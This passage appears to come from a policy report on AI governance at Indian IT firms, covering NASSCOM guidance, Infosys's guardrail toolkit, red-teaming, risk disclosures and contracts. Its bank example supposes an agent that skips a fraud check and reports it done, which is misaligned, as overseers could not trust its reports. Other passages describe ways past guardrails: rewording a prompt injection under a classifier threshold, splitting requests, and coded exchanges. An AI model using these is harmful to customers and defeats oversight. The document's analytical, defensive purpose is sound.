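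Agents differ from chatbots in ways that make this a large omission. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from several national cyber security agencies, describes an agent as a model combined with outside tools, data sources, memory and a way of planning its work. *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) emphasises that agents act in many steps, so a small early mistake can grow into a large one. Amlan Mohanty, the lead writer of the IT ministry's 2025 guidelines, interviewed people at several AI companies for the paper. One interviewee estimated the danger as the probability of error multiplied by the number of steps.

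This rule of thumb works well when errors are rare. If each of *n* steps independently goes wrong with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose the bank's agent takes twenty steps to settle a complaint and gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance of at least one error is about 18%, close to the 20% the rule gives. A team that tested the steps one at a time would record a 99% success rate, even though the agent would make a mistake on nearly one complaint in five. Some of these mistakes would be harmless, and the agent might correct others. The Playbook includes no prompt for developers to test a whole sequence of actions.

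The third flaw will probably go undetected at this stage. A bank's red teamers will try to steal its money and its customers' data, but they have no particular reason to test whether the model could break into a power company. The firm should review the original developer's safeguards against unlawful output. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, and no prompt advises the firm to retest the refusals afterwards.

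*Deployment.* The firm tries the agent on 2,000 complaints before offering it to everybody. This trial should reveal any common fault, but it may miss rare ones. If the agent opens the wrong account once in every 10,000 complaints, the chance that the trial contains no such case is 0.9999 to the power of 2,000, or about 82%. If the bank then receives 10,000 complaints a day, it should expect this error about once a day.

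After launch, the firm should monitor the agent for changes in its data and performance, set up some way to audit it, and be able to switch it off. The Playbook's general advice on human control could be valuable here if the firm interprets it well. For instance, a circuit breaker could suspend the agent's access whenever it opens an account unrelated to the complaint it is handling. This would be much faster than relying on someone to notice the problem and use a kill switch. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything that large numbers of agents do.

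Rollback is less useful for an agent than for a chatbot. The firm can restore last week's version of the agent, but this does not recover a refund that a fraudster has already withdrawn or undo the disclosure of a customer's bank statement to a stranger. One executive told Mohanty about agents that mistakenly deleted all the code of a working product. Restoring an earlier version of the model would not recover that code.

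If the agent shows one customer's account to another, the prompts on data breaches should lead the firm to check whether it must inform the authorities. But if an engineer happens to discover that the model is good at hacking, the firm may not tell anyone outside. The disaster recovery plan should include ways for stakeholders to communicate, and on a generous reading these include the model's developer, but no prompt recommends warning the developer or the other companies that have downloaded the same model.

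A firm that followed both guides carefully would therefore probably prevent the leak from the training data. It would have a reasonable chance of finding the agent's excessive access, but would have to devise the remedy itself. It would find the dangerous capability only if the original developer had disclosed it or somebody on the team was unusually curious. Mohanty also uses a retail bank to show how an agent's failure can spread from individual customers to the business, to society and eventually to national security. The Playbook protects the bank's customers much better than it protects the business, society or national security.

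### No second edition, and no code for agents

Shekhar and Mithal promised future versions of the Playbook because AI was changing quickly. As of December 2026, NASSCOM does not appear to have published a new version or a separate code for AI agents.

NASSCOM advertised its one-day Agentic AI Confluence in 2025 as a source of a "strategic blueprint" for trustworthy systems, but the conference does not seem to have produced a code. In June 2026 NASSCOM and a project of the United Nations human rights office held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi. Prokerala's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026) reports that the two bodies wanted to move from high-level principles to practical measures based on human rights, but it mentions no new code.

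NASSCOM's sister body, DSCI, has published more, though most of it is also about compliance. In June 2025 it issued a model AI policy that companies can adapt. The policy's aims include customer privacy, security throughout a system's life, clear roles for the people who oversee AI, and compliance with the rules of India's central bank. The chief executive's review of the year in DSCI's *Annual Report 2025-26* lists a new professional certificate in AI governance and summaries of policy documents, but no guidance on agents. In October 2026 DSCI published a guide to legal liability for agents, which Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a discussion paper still open to comments.

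In March, Mohanty had recommended a more ambitious approach, in which frontier developers and major deployers would make voluntary commitments on agents and independent bodies would verify them. NASSCOM is well placed to organise this because its members include many of the companies that build agents for banks, insurers and retailers. There also seems to be some demand. In an undated Economic Times report, reposted by telecomlive as *Why IT needs framework for responsible agentic AI*, executives from companies including Infosys and Tech Mahindra agreed that the industry needed standards for agents and warned of "potentially perilous" outcomes.

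The firms have meanwhile started to build their own controls. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *Indian IT firms develop AI agent controls as security concerns rise* that TCS described an "agentic control plane" to investors as an increasingly important layer for governing agents and managing their costs.

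## Responsible-AI tools and services from Infosys, TCS and Wipro

NASSCOM's codes leave most of the engineering to its members, and several of the largest sell that engineering to clients. Infosys has made much of its work public. In February 2025 it launched the Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of open-source software. In 2026 it published a client case study and its answers to an international questionnaire on AI risk. TCS and Wipro sell competing services, but Infosys' software is only indirect evidence about those services.

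AIwire's *Infosys Launches Open-Source Responsible AI Toolkit* (2025), a copy of the launch announcement, lists privacy breaches and security attacks first among the problems the toolkit is meant to detect. Infosys's product page adds biased output, harmful content, copyright infringement, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and "malicious use". Of these, only "malicious use" could include a catastrophe, and the page does not define the term.

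### Scan, Shield and Steer

The toolkit is part of Infosys' Responsible AI Suite. Infosys introduced the suite in February 2024 as a set of more than ten offerings, according to a press release carried by AAP, the Australian news agency. Infosys' *Responsible AI Framework for Ethical Enterprise Innovation* sorts the offerings into three groups.

Through the five Scan services, all of which involve regulation or compliance, staff identify the rules and risks that apply to a client. They follow new regulations and threats, assess how ready the client is, audit its systems against existing standards and track the compliance status of each AI project.

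Shield, the technical group, includes the toolkit and other guardrails, which are programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block or alter them. Infosys also offers to redesign a client's workflow so that staff can catch an AI failure before it spreads. Under Steer, consultants set up a client's responsible-AI department, decide how its staff should escalate problems, and plan for an AI crisis. Infosys also lists legal reviews of contracts with AI vendors.

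These are useful services, and Infosys sells them mostly as protection for the buyer. *Why AI guardrails are critical for responsible AI adoption*, from the group's outsourcing arm, Infosys BPM, bases its case on the cost of data breaches, which it puts at a record average of $10.22 million in the United States. On the toolkit's product page, Infosys promises start-ups that they can avoid "legal pitfalls and reputational risks". It advertises similar services to British public bodies on the UK government's procurement site.

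Infosys's Responsible AI Office leads this work. It also oversees AI projects inside the company and takes part in paid work for clients. This gives its staff practical experience, but the people who might have to restrain a project also help the firm win business.

### What the toolkit contains

SourcePulse, a site that tracks software projects, lists separate modules in the *Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit* for moderation, explainability, fairness, hallucination, privacy, safety and security. A developer's program sends a module text, an image or a dataset and gets back a score, an explanation or a cleaned-up version.

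Some of the modules are for models that sort or predict, such as the loan models in NASSCOM's first guide. One fairness measure, statistical parity difference, compares how often two groups get the favourable result. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 15 percentage points. The toolkit can also adjust a model towards "equalized odds", meaning that it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups.

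These two ideas of fairness can conflict. Suppose a model approves 90% of the people who would repay a loan and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. If 80% of one group would repay, the model approves 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76% of them. If 60% of the other group would repay, it approves 62%. The model satisfies equalized odds, but the groups' approval rates differ by 14 percentage points. The software can calculate both measures, but the lender still has to choose between them, probably with legal advice.

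The toolkit provides explanations using two well-known methods, SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each piece of information, such as income or postcode, contributed to a model's decision. It also offers hallucination scores for language-model systems that retrieve documents and answer from them. Infosys also describes a "chain of verification", which uses a series of questions to test an answer for consistency. This can expose a contradiction, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it when questioned.

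The security module in Infosys's toolkit is the part most relevant to severe harm. SourcePulse lists two red-teaming methods for it, PAIR and TAP, in which one language model attacks another. The attacking model writes a prompt and revises it based on the reply; TAP also tries several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. If someone gave the attacking model that goal, either method could test whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, but Infosys does not advertise any such test. It is unclear how complete the module is, because SourcePulse lists both methods as features but describes advanced red teaming as still to come.

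### How a message passes through the guardrails

Infosys' *How LLM guardrails safeguard your enterprise AI journey* recommends checking requests before they reach the language model and answers before the user sees them. A request that fails can be blocked, refused or sent back for rewording.

Messages can be checked in two ways. In the "template-based" method, a language model reads the message and prewritten instructions, then judges whether the message breaks a policy. The model can consider the user's intent, but it adds cost and delay. The "model-based" method uses small classifiers, each trained to recognise one kind of problem. They are faster, but Infosys warns that they can miss rare or unfamiliar cases. It recommends using both methods where the client can afford to.

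Infosys' *Moderation Layer*, the manual for this part of the toolkit, describes six main model-based checks on a request:

| Check | What it looks for | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions planted in the text to hijack the model | Confidence score against a threshold |
| Jailbreak | Attempts to get round the system's rules | Similarity score against a threshold |
| Privacy | Aadhaar (national identity), passport and tax numbers, and other chosen types | Matches against the client's list of types to block |
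| Profanity | Swear words | Number of words against a limit |
| Toxicity | Insults, threats, obscenity, attacks on identity and similar language | Several scores against a threshold |
| Restricted topics | Explosives, terrorism, politics or other topics the client chooses | Classifier's judgement of the topic |

In its installation notes, Infosys describes its *Responsible-AI-Moderation Model* as a "wrapper" for existing AI models, which the user downloads separately. It uses Detoxify, a free classifier, to detect toxicity. Reusing tested components is normal and sensible in software, but the guardrail will also miss what those components fail to detect.

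The restricted-topic check uses models that can handle topics they were not specifically trained on. Such a model typically estimates whether a sentence like "This text is about explosives" follows from the user's message. A client can therefore add "nerve agents" to the list by typing the words, and can remove "explosives" just as easily, as a mining company would probably have to do.

For jailbreaks, the software appears to compare the new message with known examples. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A reworded version of a known jailbreak will score high, but a new kind of jailbreak may not.

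Some personal data are easier to detect because they have a fixed form. Indian tax numbers consist of five letters, four digits and another letter, so a short rule can find most of them. Detecting names and addresses requires a language model. VIPS, an Indian college, describes Presidio, a free Microsoft tool with ready-made recognisers for tax and Aadhaar numbers.

### A fraudster writes to the bank

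Suppose the bank with the AI complaints agent installs these guardrails. A fraudster complains in Hindi that a shop charged him twice, then adds an instruction to show him the last ten customers' statements.

The software can detect the language and translate the message into English through a Google or Microsoft service. The injection classifier then gives it a score of, say, 0.93. If the bank has set its threshold at 0.7, the software blocks the message. The fraudster tries again with subtler wording that scores 0.6, so the new message passes the injection check. It is also polite and contains no mention of explosives or anyone's tax number, so it passes the other checks too.

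The agent follows the instruction and opens ten accounts. Before the reply goes out, the software repeats the checks for privacy, profanity, toxicity and restricted topics. The privacy check may detect the account numbers if the bank has set it to look for them, but it identifies only the type of number, not whose it is. To stop the fraudster, the bank would have to block every account number, which would also prevent the agent from confirming an honest customer's own details. The bank still needs to prevent the agent from opening any account except the complainant's, a remedy missing from NASSCOM's Playbook.

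Honest customers can have the opposite problem. Someone who has lost her savings and swears about it three times may fail the profanity check.

The software does not repeat the injection and jailbreak checks on the reply, because Infosys expects that a model's answer may not contain such attacks. This is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers go to a person, but riskier when one AI agent passes its answer to another, since the first agent may copy a planted instruction into its output. The bank could treat each handover as a new request and run the checks again, which would add delay.

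### The elevator checks

The manual's description of the template-based checks is much less reassuring. It covers thirteen checks on a request. Seven concern the quality of the writing, including grammar, fluency and politeness, or of the retrieved documents, and the descriptions of three others contain text about elevators.

The entry for the "evaluator check" describes how a building might review requests for elevator repairs. The next entry, for an advanced jailbreak check, opens with the words "assuming 'elevator check' is a misnomer or typo". The third, for a random noise check, describes a procedure in which "random elevators are checked for unusual noises". The entries read as though someone asked a chatbot to explain the names of the checks and pasted in the answers.

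The code behind these checks may work well. The random noise check may be a version of SmoothLLM, a published defence that makes small random changes to several copies of a prompt and compares the results. Many jailbreaks stop working when a few characters change. But a bank's engineer could not learn this from the manual, and the company seems to have published this page with little human review, although it sells careful human oversight of AI output.

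The installation notes also show a fault in the privacy check, the protection clients are most likely to want. The software does not recognise passport numbers until the user changes a setting on line 98 of one file. An engineer who missed the note could deploy the software believing that it protected passport numbers. To its credit, Infosys published the material, which lets outsiders find these problems, while a competitor's closed product could have worse ones that outsiders cannot see.

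### Accuracy, upkeep and use

Neither the manual nor the installation notes gives figures for how many attacks the checks catch or how many harmless messages they block. Clients need both figures because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a company's chatbot receives a million messages, ten of which ask for help with a serious crime. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones will stop nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless messages. Only about one blocked message in 1,100 is dangerous. The company will hear customers' complaints long before it hears about a prevented crime, so it will be tempted to make the filter less strict.

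The product page describes the toolkit's trials with companies, universities and public bodies as "a resounding success" but doesn't give the results. It also includes praise from Sunil Abraham, a public policy director at Meta, and Abhishek Singh, the official who launched NASSCOM's Resource Kit, but neither mentions how well the software performed.

It is also unclear whether multilingual support already works, which is important for a company whose customers write in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. The manual describes translation into English as a working feature, while SourcePulse describes multilingual support as planned. A client can turn translation off. Infosys advises companies to translate text in other languages before checking it, unless the guardrail already supports the language, and to keep checks in the original language where needed.

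The code has had some maintenance but little public attention. Good First Issue's *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit*, another tracking page, dates the latest change to 3 December 2025 and lists 33 unresolved issues, 54 copies made by other developers and 263 "stars", which are similar to bookmarks. By about May 2026, SourcePulse counted 274 stars and put the latest change two months earlier. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has an entry titled *Infosys Responsible AI Toolkit* in its catalogue of AI tools. The entry contains no reported uses, and the OECD does not vet the tools it lists. Companies may well use the software without reporting it, but eleven new stars in about five months do not suggest that many outsiders are checking it for faults.

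The toolkit works best with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which requires a subscription. Companies that prefer another language model must adjust the software themselves.

### Sixty thousand attacks

Infosys has published more figures about its red-teaming service. Infosys BPM's *Hacking Away at AI, Ethically* (2026) describes work for a large electronics manufacturer whose employees used an AI system for various tasks. The system could generate code and interact with several outside applications, and nobody had tested its security rigorously. Infosys does not name the manufacturer and has changed the names of the people involved.

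The team first studied how the system was built. It then assembled 60,000 prompts in nine risk areas, combined them with more than 40 attack techniques, and ran them automatically. Specialists also attacked the system by hand and tested its image filters with safe and unsafe pictures. Infosys says it found and mitigated more than 4,200 vulnerabilities through the automated tests, or about 7% of the prompts. The specialists found 210 more in 320 attempts, or about 66%.

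The gap between these two rates is the most instructive result, because it suggests that a client should not take much comfort from a low attack success rate in automated tests. The figures do not prove that a specialist is nine times as effective, since the two sets of attacks were different and a person can learn from one failure before trying again.

The other numbers are harder to interpret. If 500 prompts succeed because of one missing filter, a tester could count one vulnerability or 500, and Infosys does not explain how it counted. It calls the 210 manual findings "unique" in one place and "high risk" in another. It also does not report a second round of attacks after the repairs, which would have shown how many still worked.

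Infosys also doesn't name the nine areas of risk. It says the client worried about data integrity, compliance and operational reliability, and it claims a lower risk of regulatory breaches as one of the benefits. Nothing in the case indicates that the team included prompts about weapons or attacks on power grids, though it may have. Infosys also doesn't describe testing whether an AI agent would deceive its users or exceed its permissions when it had a reason to. The same team probably has most of the skills for such work, but a client would have to ask for it or Infosys would have to insist on it.

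### Could Infosys refuse a client?

In January 2026 Infosys described its internal rules in answers to a questionnaire from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative through which organisations explain how they manage the risks of advanced AI (Infosys, 2026). The answers are self-reported, but they are more specific than a sales page.

Infosys sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: prohibited, high, limited and minimal. Prohibited systems pose an unacceptable risk to fundamental rights and safety. High-risk systems must meet strict obligations before deployment. Every AI project must undergo an impact and risk assessment, including checks on privacy and intellectual property, and the project team must reduce any risks it finds. Red teaming takes place before a system goes live.

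Infosys goes further than NASSCOM's Resource Kit, which lets a firm continue a high-risk project and monitor it closely. Infosys says there is a category of work it does not allow. However, it gives no examples of prohibited systems, and it does not say who decides whether a project is prohibited, whether a sales executive can appeal, or whether the firm has ever turned down a paying client on these grounds.

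The four levels closely resemble those in the European Union's AI Act, and both have the limitation of classifying a system mainly by its use. The bank's complaints agent would probably count as limited risk because it answers questions about card payments, even if its model were highly skilled at hacking. The EU addresses this through separate duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. When asked in the questionnaire about "systemic risks", the term often used for large-scale dangers from such models, Infosys wrote about identifying the risk of each "Use case implementation". It never mentioned weapons, deception by AI or loss of human control in its answers.

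The Responsible AI Office keeps central records of incidents, investigates their causes and tracks the repairs. It also watches for new vulnerabilities, works out which projects they affect and sends those teams a fix. This could be valuable in a firm with thousands of projects, because if one team found that a popular model could be hijacked through a calendar invitation, the office could warn every other team using that model.

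Whether Infosys warns people outside the company depends largely on its contracts. All five of its answers on transparency refer to what clients require or what their contracts allow. It informs clients and regulators about incidents "as appropriate" and reports them publicly only when a law or contract requires it. Whether users are told that they are talking to an AI also depends on the client's requirements. Contractors normally have a duty of confidentiality, and a bank would not hire a firm that published the bank's weaknesses. But confidentiality could delay a warning to another company's customers about a dangerous fault in a shared model.

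Outside auditors periodically review the firm's AI management for an international certificate, and industry analysts compare its practices with competitors'. Neither arrangement gives outsiders the power to stop a project.

### Where the guardrails help against severe misuse

Guardrails that clients buy to protect themselves can also make serious crimes harder to commit. If someone asks a retailer's chatbot how to build a bomb, the restricted-topic check should stop the request, even if the retailer only wants to avoid bad publicity. An optional check can reject messages that contain computer code, which would make it harder to use a customer-service bot to improve malware. The injection check makes it harder for an attacker to take over an AI agent and use its access to reach other systems. Clients can also use logs of blocked requests to spot someone who keeps trying.

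Infosys also has a guardrail for training data. According to Infosys, the guardrail works with software from the chipmaker Nvidia to find bias, safety and privacy problems in large datasets. Clients can change its instructions, so an engineer could adapt it to look for the weapons information that developers should leave out under NASSCOM's Playbook.

This protection applies only to people who use the guarded system, because the filters sit outside the model and leave its knowledge unchanged. If the retailer uses an open-weight model, the would-be bomber can download the same model and run it at home without the filters.

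A patient user can also divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, asking about the properties of a solvent in one message, laboratory ventilation in another and suppliers in a third. A check that reads each message separately may find nothing wrong. Two checkpoints are better than one, and if each missed 10% of dangerous exchanges independently, only 1% would get past both. But both can miss the same exchanges. For example, someone who asks in a private code and gets the answer in the same code may fool both for the same reason.

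Text filters are weakest against an AI agent that misbehaves on its own initiative. Suppose the bank's agent skips a fraud check to save time, then reports that it completed the check. Every filter may pass the report because it is polite, fluent and relevant, with no swear words or personal data. A guardrail that checks only requests and replies might also miss an agent that uses a valid password to enter a system it should have left alone. Infosys acknowledges that problems such as injection and leaks become more serious when a model's output triggers further actions. Its offer to add people and alerts to a client's workflow could help, as long as the alerts are based on what the agent did rather than what it reported.

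### TCS, Wipro and the other firms

TCS, Wipro, HCLTech and Tech Mahindra work under much the same kind of client contracts as Infosys, so they have similar reasons to concentrate on privacy, fairness, security and compliance. This inference is based on how the firms earn their money, and it doesn't show what their software tests for or whether their internal committees can refuse a project. Any of them may do considerably better or worse than Infosys on either point.

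TCS has described to its investors an "agentic control plane", which addresses a problem that text filters handle badly. A control plane is software that manages other programs. One designed for AI agents could give each agent an identity, limit the systems it can enter, record its actions and cut off its access. At the bank, it could prevent the complaints agent from opening a stranger's account, however persuasive the fraudster was. TCS's control plane is also meant to manage costs, and these controls could help with that because an out-of-control agent adds to costs.

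Its value for safety would depend on which actions it can block, whether an agent can change its own permissions, who can override a block, and what happened when testers had a capable agent try to get around it. A buyer should ask to see these details, and Wipro's clients could ask Wipro for the same.

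## What the firms tell investors and clients about AI risk

Listed companies have to warn investors about risks that they could leave out of a brochure. Shares in Infosys and Wipro trade in New York as well as in India, so both companies file a Form 20-F each year, the annual report that foreign companies submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). TCS trades only in India and does not file one. All three publish annual reports in India, which must include a sustainability report.

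### What the warnings are for

The SEC requires companies to describe the factors, specific to them or their industry, that could make their shares a risky investment. Lawyers draft these "risk factors" so that if the share price falls and investors sue, the company can show that it warned them. In its *Form 20-F* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, Wipro says openly that it wants "the protections of the safe harbor" to "the fullest extent possible". The safe harbor is a US rule that shields forecasts from some lawsuits if they come with meaningful warnings.

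A danger to the public therefore belongs in the form only if it also endangers the company. Wipro's directors could believe that AI will help someone make a biological weapon and still leave that risk out if they doubted it would cost Wipro anything.

Wipro does mention catastrophes in the form, as threats to revenue. It lists pandemics, wars, earthquakes and terrorism, and says an attack in the United States or Europe would matter because most of its revenue comes from those regions. A pandemic started with an AI model's help would hurt Wipro's business in much the same way as any other, so its lawyers have little reason to mention AI separately.

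The risks a company leaves out of its warnings are weak evidence of what it believes. An extra warning is easy to add and may defeat a lawsuit, which makes an omission slightly stronger evidence. But a company might also leave out a risk, such as its systems helping a terrorist, because admitting it would alarm clients. Changes from one year to the next are more useful evidence, because somebody had to decide to make them.

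### Wipro before and after AI agents

Wipro's *Form 20-F* (2025) covers the year to March 2025, before AI agents were widely used in businesses. The table compares its risk factors on AI and on cyberattacks with the following year's. The search terms are in brackets.

| Subject | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Client claims ("claims", "liability") | Legal liability in general | Disputes, claims, service credits and lost contracts |
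| Intellectual property ("intellectual property") | Infringement of other people's rights | Clients' demands for promises about ownership |
| Privacy ("privacy", "sensitive information") | Named | Named |
| Bias ("bias") | Named | Named |
| Regulation ("AI Act") | EU law and US state laws | EU law and similar rules elsewhere |
| Reputation ("reputation") | Named | Named |
| Lost demand ("demand") | Automation and clients' own AI | The same, plus new and cheaper competitors |
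| Cyberattack ("deepfakes", "frontier") | Deepfakes and AI-written deception | The same, plus malicious use of frontier models |
| AI agents ("agentic", "autonomous") | Not named | Named |
| Harm to outsiders ("society", "third parties") | Harm to individuals or society | Harm to clients, their customers or other third parties |
| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control ("catastrophic", "weapon", "biological", "loss of control") | Not named | Not named |

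The wording changed as agents spread. In 2026 Wipro warned that some AI systems may work with limited human intervention, which makes unintended outcomes more likely. This is the closest Wipro comes to describing loss of control. The results it lists are delays, poor quality, missed service levels and cancelled contracts. That description would easily cover an agent that deleted a client's records, but not one that resisted being switched off.

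The new reference to frontier models is more striking because a crippling cyberattack is one of the catastrophic risks. Wipro describes itself mainly as a possible victim, though it accepts that attackers may be after its customers' systems, as in the Target theft. It treats such an attack as a source of claims and lost business, and does not say how far the damage might spread.

Wipro also dropped the word "society" from its warning about bad AI practices. In 2025 it said they could harm "individuals or society", whereas in 2026 it referred to clients, their customers and other third parties. The change may mean little. "Third parties" could include anyone injured by an AI-assisted weapon, and in both years Wipro mentioned the harm because the company might have to pay for it.

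In 2025 Wipro also said that closer regulatory scrutiny obliged it to keep a detailed inventory of every AI system it develops and deploys with clients. Such a list, like the central records at Infosys, would help the firm trace every project affected by a dangerous model. Wipro omitted the statement from its 2026 risk factor on AI, though it may well still keep the inventory.

Wipro also changed the order of the risks. The 2025 text began with flawed algorithms and the harm they might do, then turned to competition. In the 2026 text, the first risk is that Wipro's AI business will disappoint, the second is that AI will reduce demand for its services, and flawed output comes third. Free Press Journal's *Wipro flags rising AI risks, warns of legal, financial impact* presented the warning as news, but Wipro had used the same heading for it a year earlier.

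### Infosys and the "existential question"

In the risk summary of Infosys's Form 20-F for the year to March 2024, the first six groups of risks cover markets, investments, costs, staff, contracts and operations, and none of their 26 headings mentions AI (Infosys, 2024). Generative AI appears only in the standard caution about forecasts, as an example of technological disruption. Five of the seven headings on operations mention damage to reputation or to the firm's standing with clients and regulators. Infosys had recent reason to worry about such damage because intruders had taken data from McCamish, its American insurance-services subsidiary. It warned investors that it might face further costs, including indemnities and damages.

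That summary predates the spread of AI agents, so it is a poor guide to what Infosys thinks now. When Infosys announced its latest Form 20-F in June 2026, it named artificial intelligence as well as generative AI in its caution about forecasts (Infosys, 2026). It still listed both as examples of disruption, between geopolitics and regulation.

Most shareholders probably care mainly about disruption. Infosys's *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) shows that revenue rose by 4.6% in dollars to $20.2 billion, while the company's market value fell by 28% to $54.8 billion. Many things move a share price, but Nandan Nilekani, the firm's chairman, acknowledged in his *Chairman's message* (2026) that doubts about Infosys had grown louder with AI. He described one question as existential: "If coding becomes automated, then why are we needed at all?"

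In his letter to Infosys shareholders, Nilekani used "existential" to refer to the company's survival, whereas people who study catastrophic risk use it for threats to humanity's survival. A keyword search of annual reports can't distinguish these uses, so the results need checking by hand.

The annual report lists eleven areas of expertise for the directors. All ten directors claim expertise in risk management and eight in cybersecurity. AI is not a separate area, though it could come under information technology. A board needs someone who would think to ask whether anyone has tested a model for dangerous abilities, though that person need not be a specialist in those dangers.

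### The sustainability reports

India's securities regulator requires the country's largest listed companies to publish a Business Responsibility and Sustainability Report. This report seems a more natural place than a Form 20-F to discuss dangers to the public, because it covers a company's effects on people and the environment as well as its finances.

TCS's *Integrated Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) shows how the report is organised. The first part identifies the company, and the second covers its policies and management. The third, which takes up 40 of the 47 pages, gives figures and answers under nine principles from the government's guidelines on responsible business conduct. The principles include ethical conduct, safe and sustainable products, human rights, the environment and responsible dealings with consumers, but none is specifically about AI.

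Companies choose which issues to list as important, so a company may include AI misuse. But the standard form has a field for the number of data breaches and none for the number of serious AI incidents, or for whether the company checks the models it uses for dangerous capabilities. Companies tend to build systems for counting what they have to report, so they may not keep count of serious AI incidents.

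The regulator could change this fairly easily by adding one question. Infosys' *Business responsibility and sustainability report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, the same financial year as TCS's, so the two firms' answers would be comparable. They would also cover a lot of work. TCS's chief executive told shareholders that 130 of the company's 139 largest clients had chosen it as their partner for AI services.

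### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The firms speak more confidently to clients than to investors. In *Our strategy*, Infosys promises that its "AI Trust" services will let clients expand their use of AI while meeting regulatory, ethical and risk expectations. It says it already works on AI with 90% of its 200 largest clients. Wipro warns investors that its own responsible AI measures "may not prevent all risks". Both statements can be true, but clients would do well to read such warnings before buying AI services.

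A certificate is one way to back up such a promise. Infosys reports in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for AI management systems, meaning sets of policies, roles and routines. Certificates are issued by certification bodies that companies hire, not by ISO, the standards body. The certification body's auditors read a company's documents, interview staff and examine a sample of its work. Certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

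To pass, a company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat its risks, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. It must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. This last requirement goes further than NASSCOM's risk tool, which measures almost all harm as damage to the firm. A conscientious assessor could use the requirement to point out the danger of a model that is good at hacking or biology.

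However, the standard does not require the assessor to do so. The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the auditor checks that it has a sound process and follows it. For example, the Hyderabad firm that built the bank's complaints agent could record the effects on customers, rate the danger to everyone else as negligible, have a manager approve the assessment and keep the paperwork in order. The auditor might find nothing wrong, even though nobody had tested the underlying model's hacking ability. The certificate would show that the firm had a way of managing AI risk, but not that this agent or any other system was safe.

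A certificate may cover only certain offices or activities, so a client should check that it covers their project.

Clients still have good reasons to ask for a certificate. A bank with hundreds of suppliers cannot inspect each one thoroughly, and a certificate gives the bank's buyers a common minimum standard and something to show a regulator. A certificate alone does not make the bank compliant with the EU's AI Act or any other law. On the five questions for a code, certification provides some outside checking, but it does not list dangerous capabilities, require tests for them or set a fixed point at which work must stop.

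### How a contract divides the losses

The bank's contract also protects it. Wipro told investors in 2026 that clients may want stronger terms on AI, including warranties, indemnities and audit rights.

A warranty is a promise about the work, such as that the complaints agent complies with banking rules. If the promise proves false, the bank can claim damages. An indemnity is a promise to cover a loss, usually from a third party's claim. If a customer sues the bank because the agent showed her statement to a stranger, the firm may have to pay. Wipro says its contracts often contain indemnities for data breaches, breaches of confidentiality and infringement of intellectual property. It also warns that it could face lawsuits or damages over wrong decisions or actions by AI systems it has installed.

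A liability cap limits the total damages a firm can owe a client, often to a multiple of the fees. Wipro tries to limit its liability but cannot be sure that courts will uphold the limits. Many of its client agreements have no limit for breaches of confidentiality, and government contracts may have no cap on damages.

Liability caps make sense for ordinary failures, because without them few firms would take on a small project that could bankrupt them, but they work badly for rare disasters. Suppose the firm's contract with the bank caps its liability at one year's fees, 100 million rupees, and the agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing 500 billion rupees of damage across the banking system. The expected loss is 50 million rupees, so the country would benefit greatly from a safeguard that removed the danger for 1 million. But the firm's expected liability to the bank is only 10,000 rupees,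 so the safeguard would cost the firm 100 times what it saved in expected liability.

People outside the contract might sue, since a liability cap between the firm and the bank does not normally bind them. They would have to prove fault and trace the damage to the agent. Even if they succeeded, they could not collect more than the firm and its insurers had. Wipro warns that its insurance may not cover every loss. Infosys' entire market value of $54.8 billion would cover only a small part of the losses from a pandemic.

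The firm may also be unable to recover its losses from the model's developer. Wipro notes that open-source software comes without warranties or indemnities, and open-weight models usually come on similar terms. If the Hyderabad firm promises the bank that the agent is secure, it does so without any matching promise from the model's developer. This ought to encourage the firm to test carefully, but it could equally encourage its lawyers to exclude the model from the warranty. The bank would then bear the risk, and nobody would have a duty to investigate it.

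Audit rights let the bank or its auditors inspect the work, including the agent's logs and permissions. They might well discover that the agent can open any customer's account, but they probably could not examine how another company trained the model. The bank and the firm would normally keep the findings to themselves.

Some ordinary contract clauses could discourage caution. A supplier that misses its promised service levels for speed and availability may owe the client money, so an engineer who switches off the complaints agent because it is behaving oddly may cost the firm a penalty. Wipro also lists the withdrawal of another company's AI product as a business risk. Withdrawing a dangerous model would be good for the public, but the services firm would still have a contract to fulfil. Unlimited liability for breaches of confidentiality gives the firm another reason not to warn other companies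 about a fault.

Better-drafted contracts could fix much of this. They could excuse missed service levels during a safety shutdown, let the firm report serious faults to the model's developer without naming the client, and require evidence of tests for dangerous capabilities before launch. The first two terms would cost the bank little. The third mainly protects people other than the bank, so the bank has less reason to pay for it.

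The firms may not be in a strong position to insist on tests that clients have not requested. Clients can end some of Wipro's contracts with as little as 15 days' notice. A Reuters report carried by Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, describes clients demanding steep price cuts because of AI, suppliers accused of making irrational decisions to please them, and a shift from hourly billing to payment for results. Payment for results gives suppliers a stronger reason to prevent errors that spoil the result, but not to run unrequested tests, and they can no longer bill for the hours those tests would take.

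## What surveys of Indian businesses show

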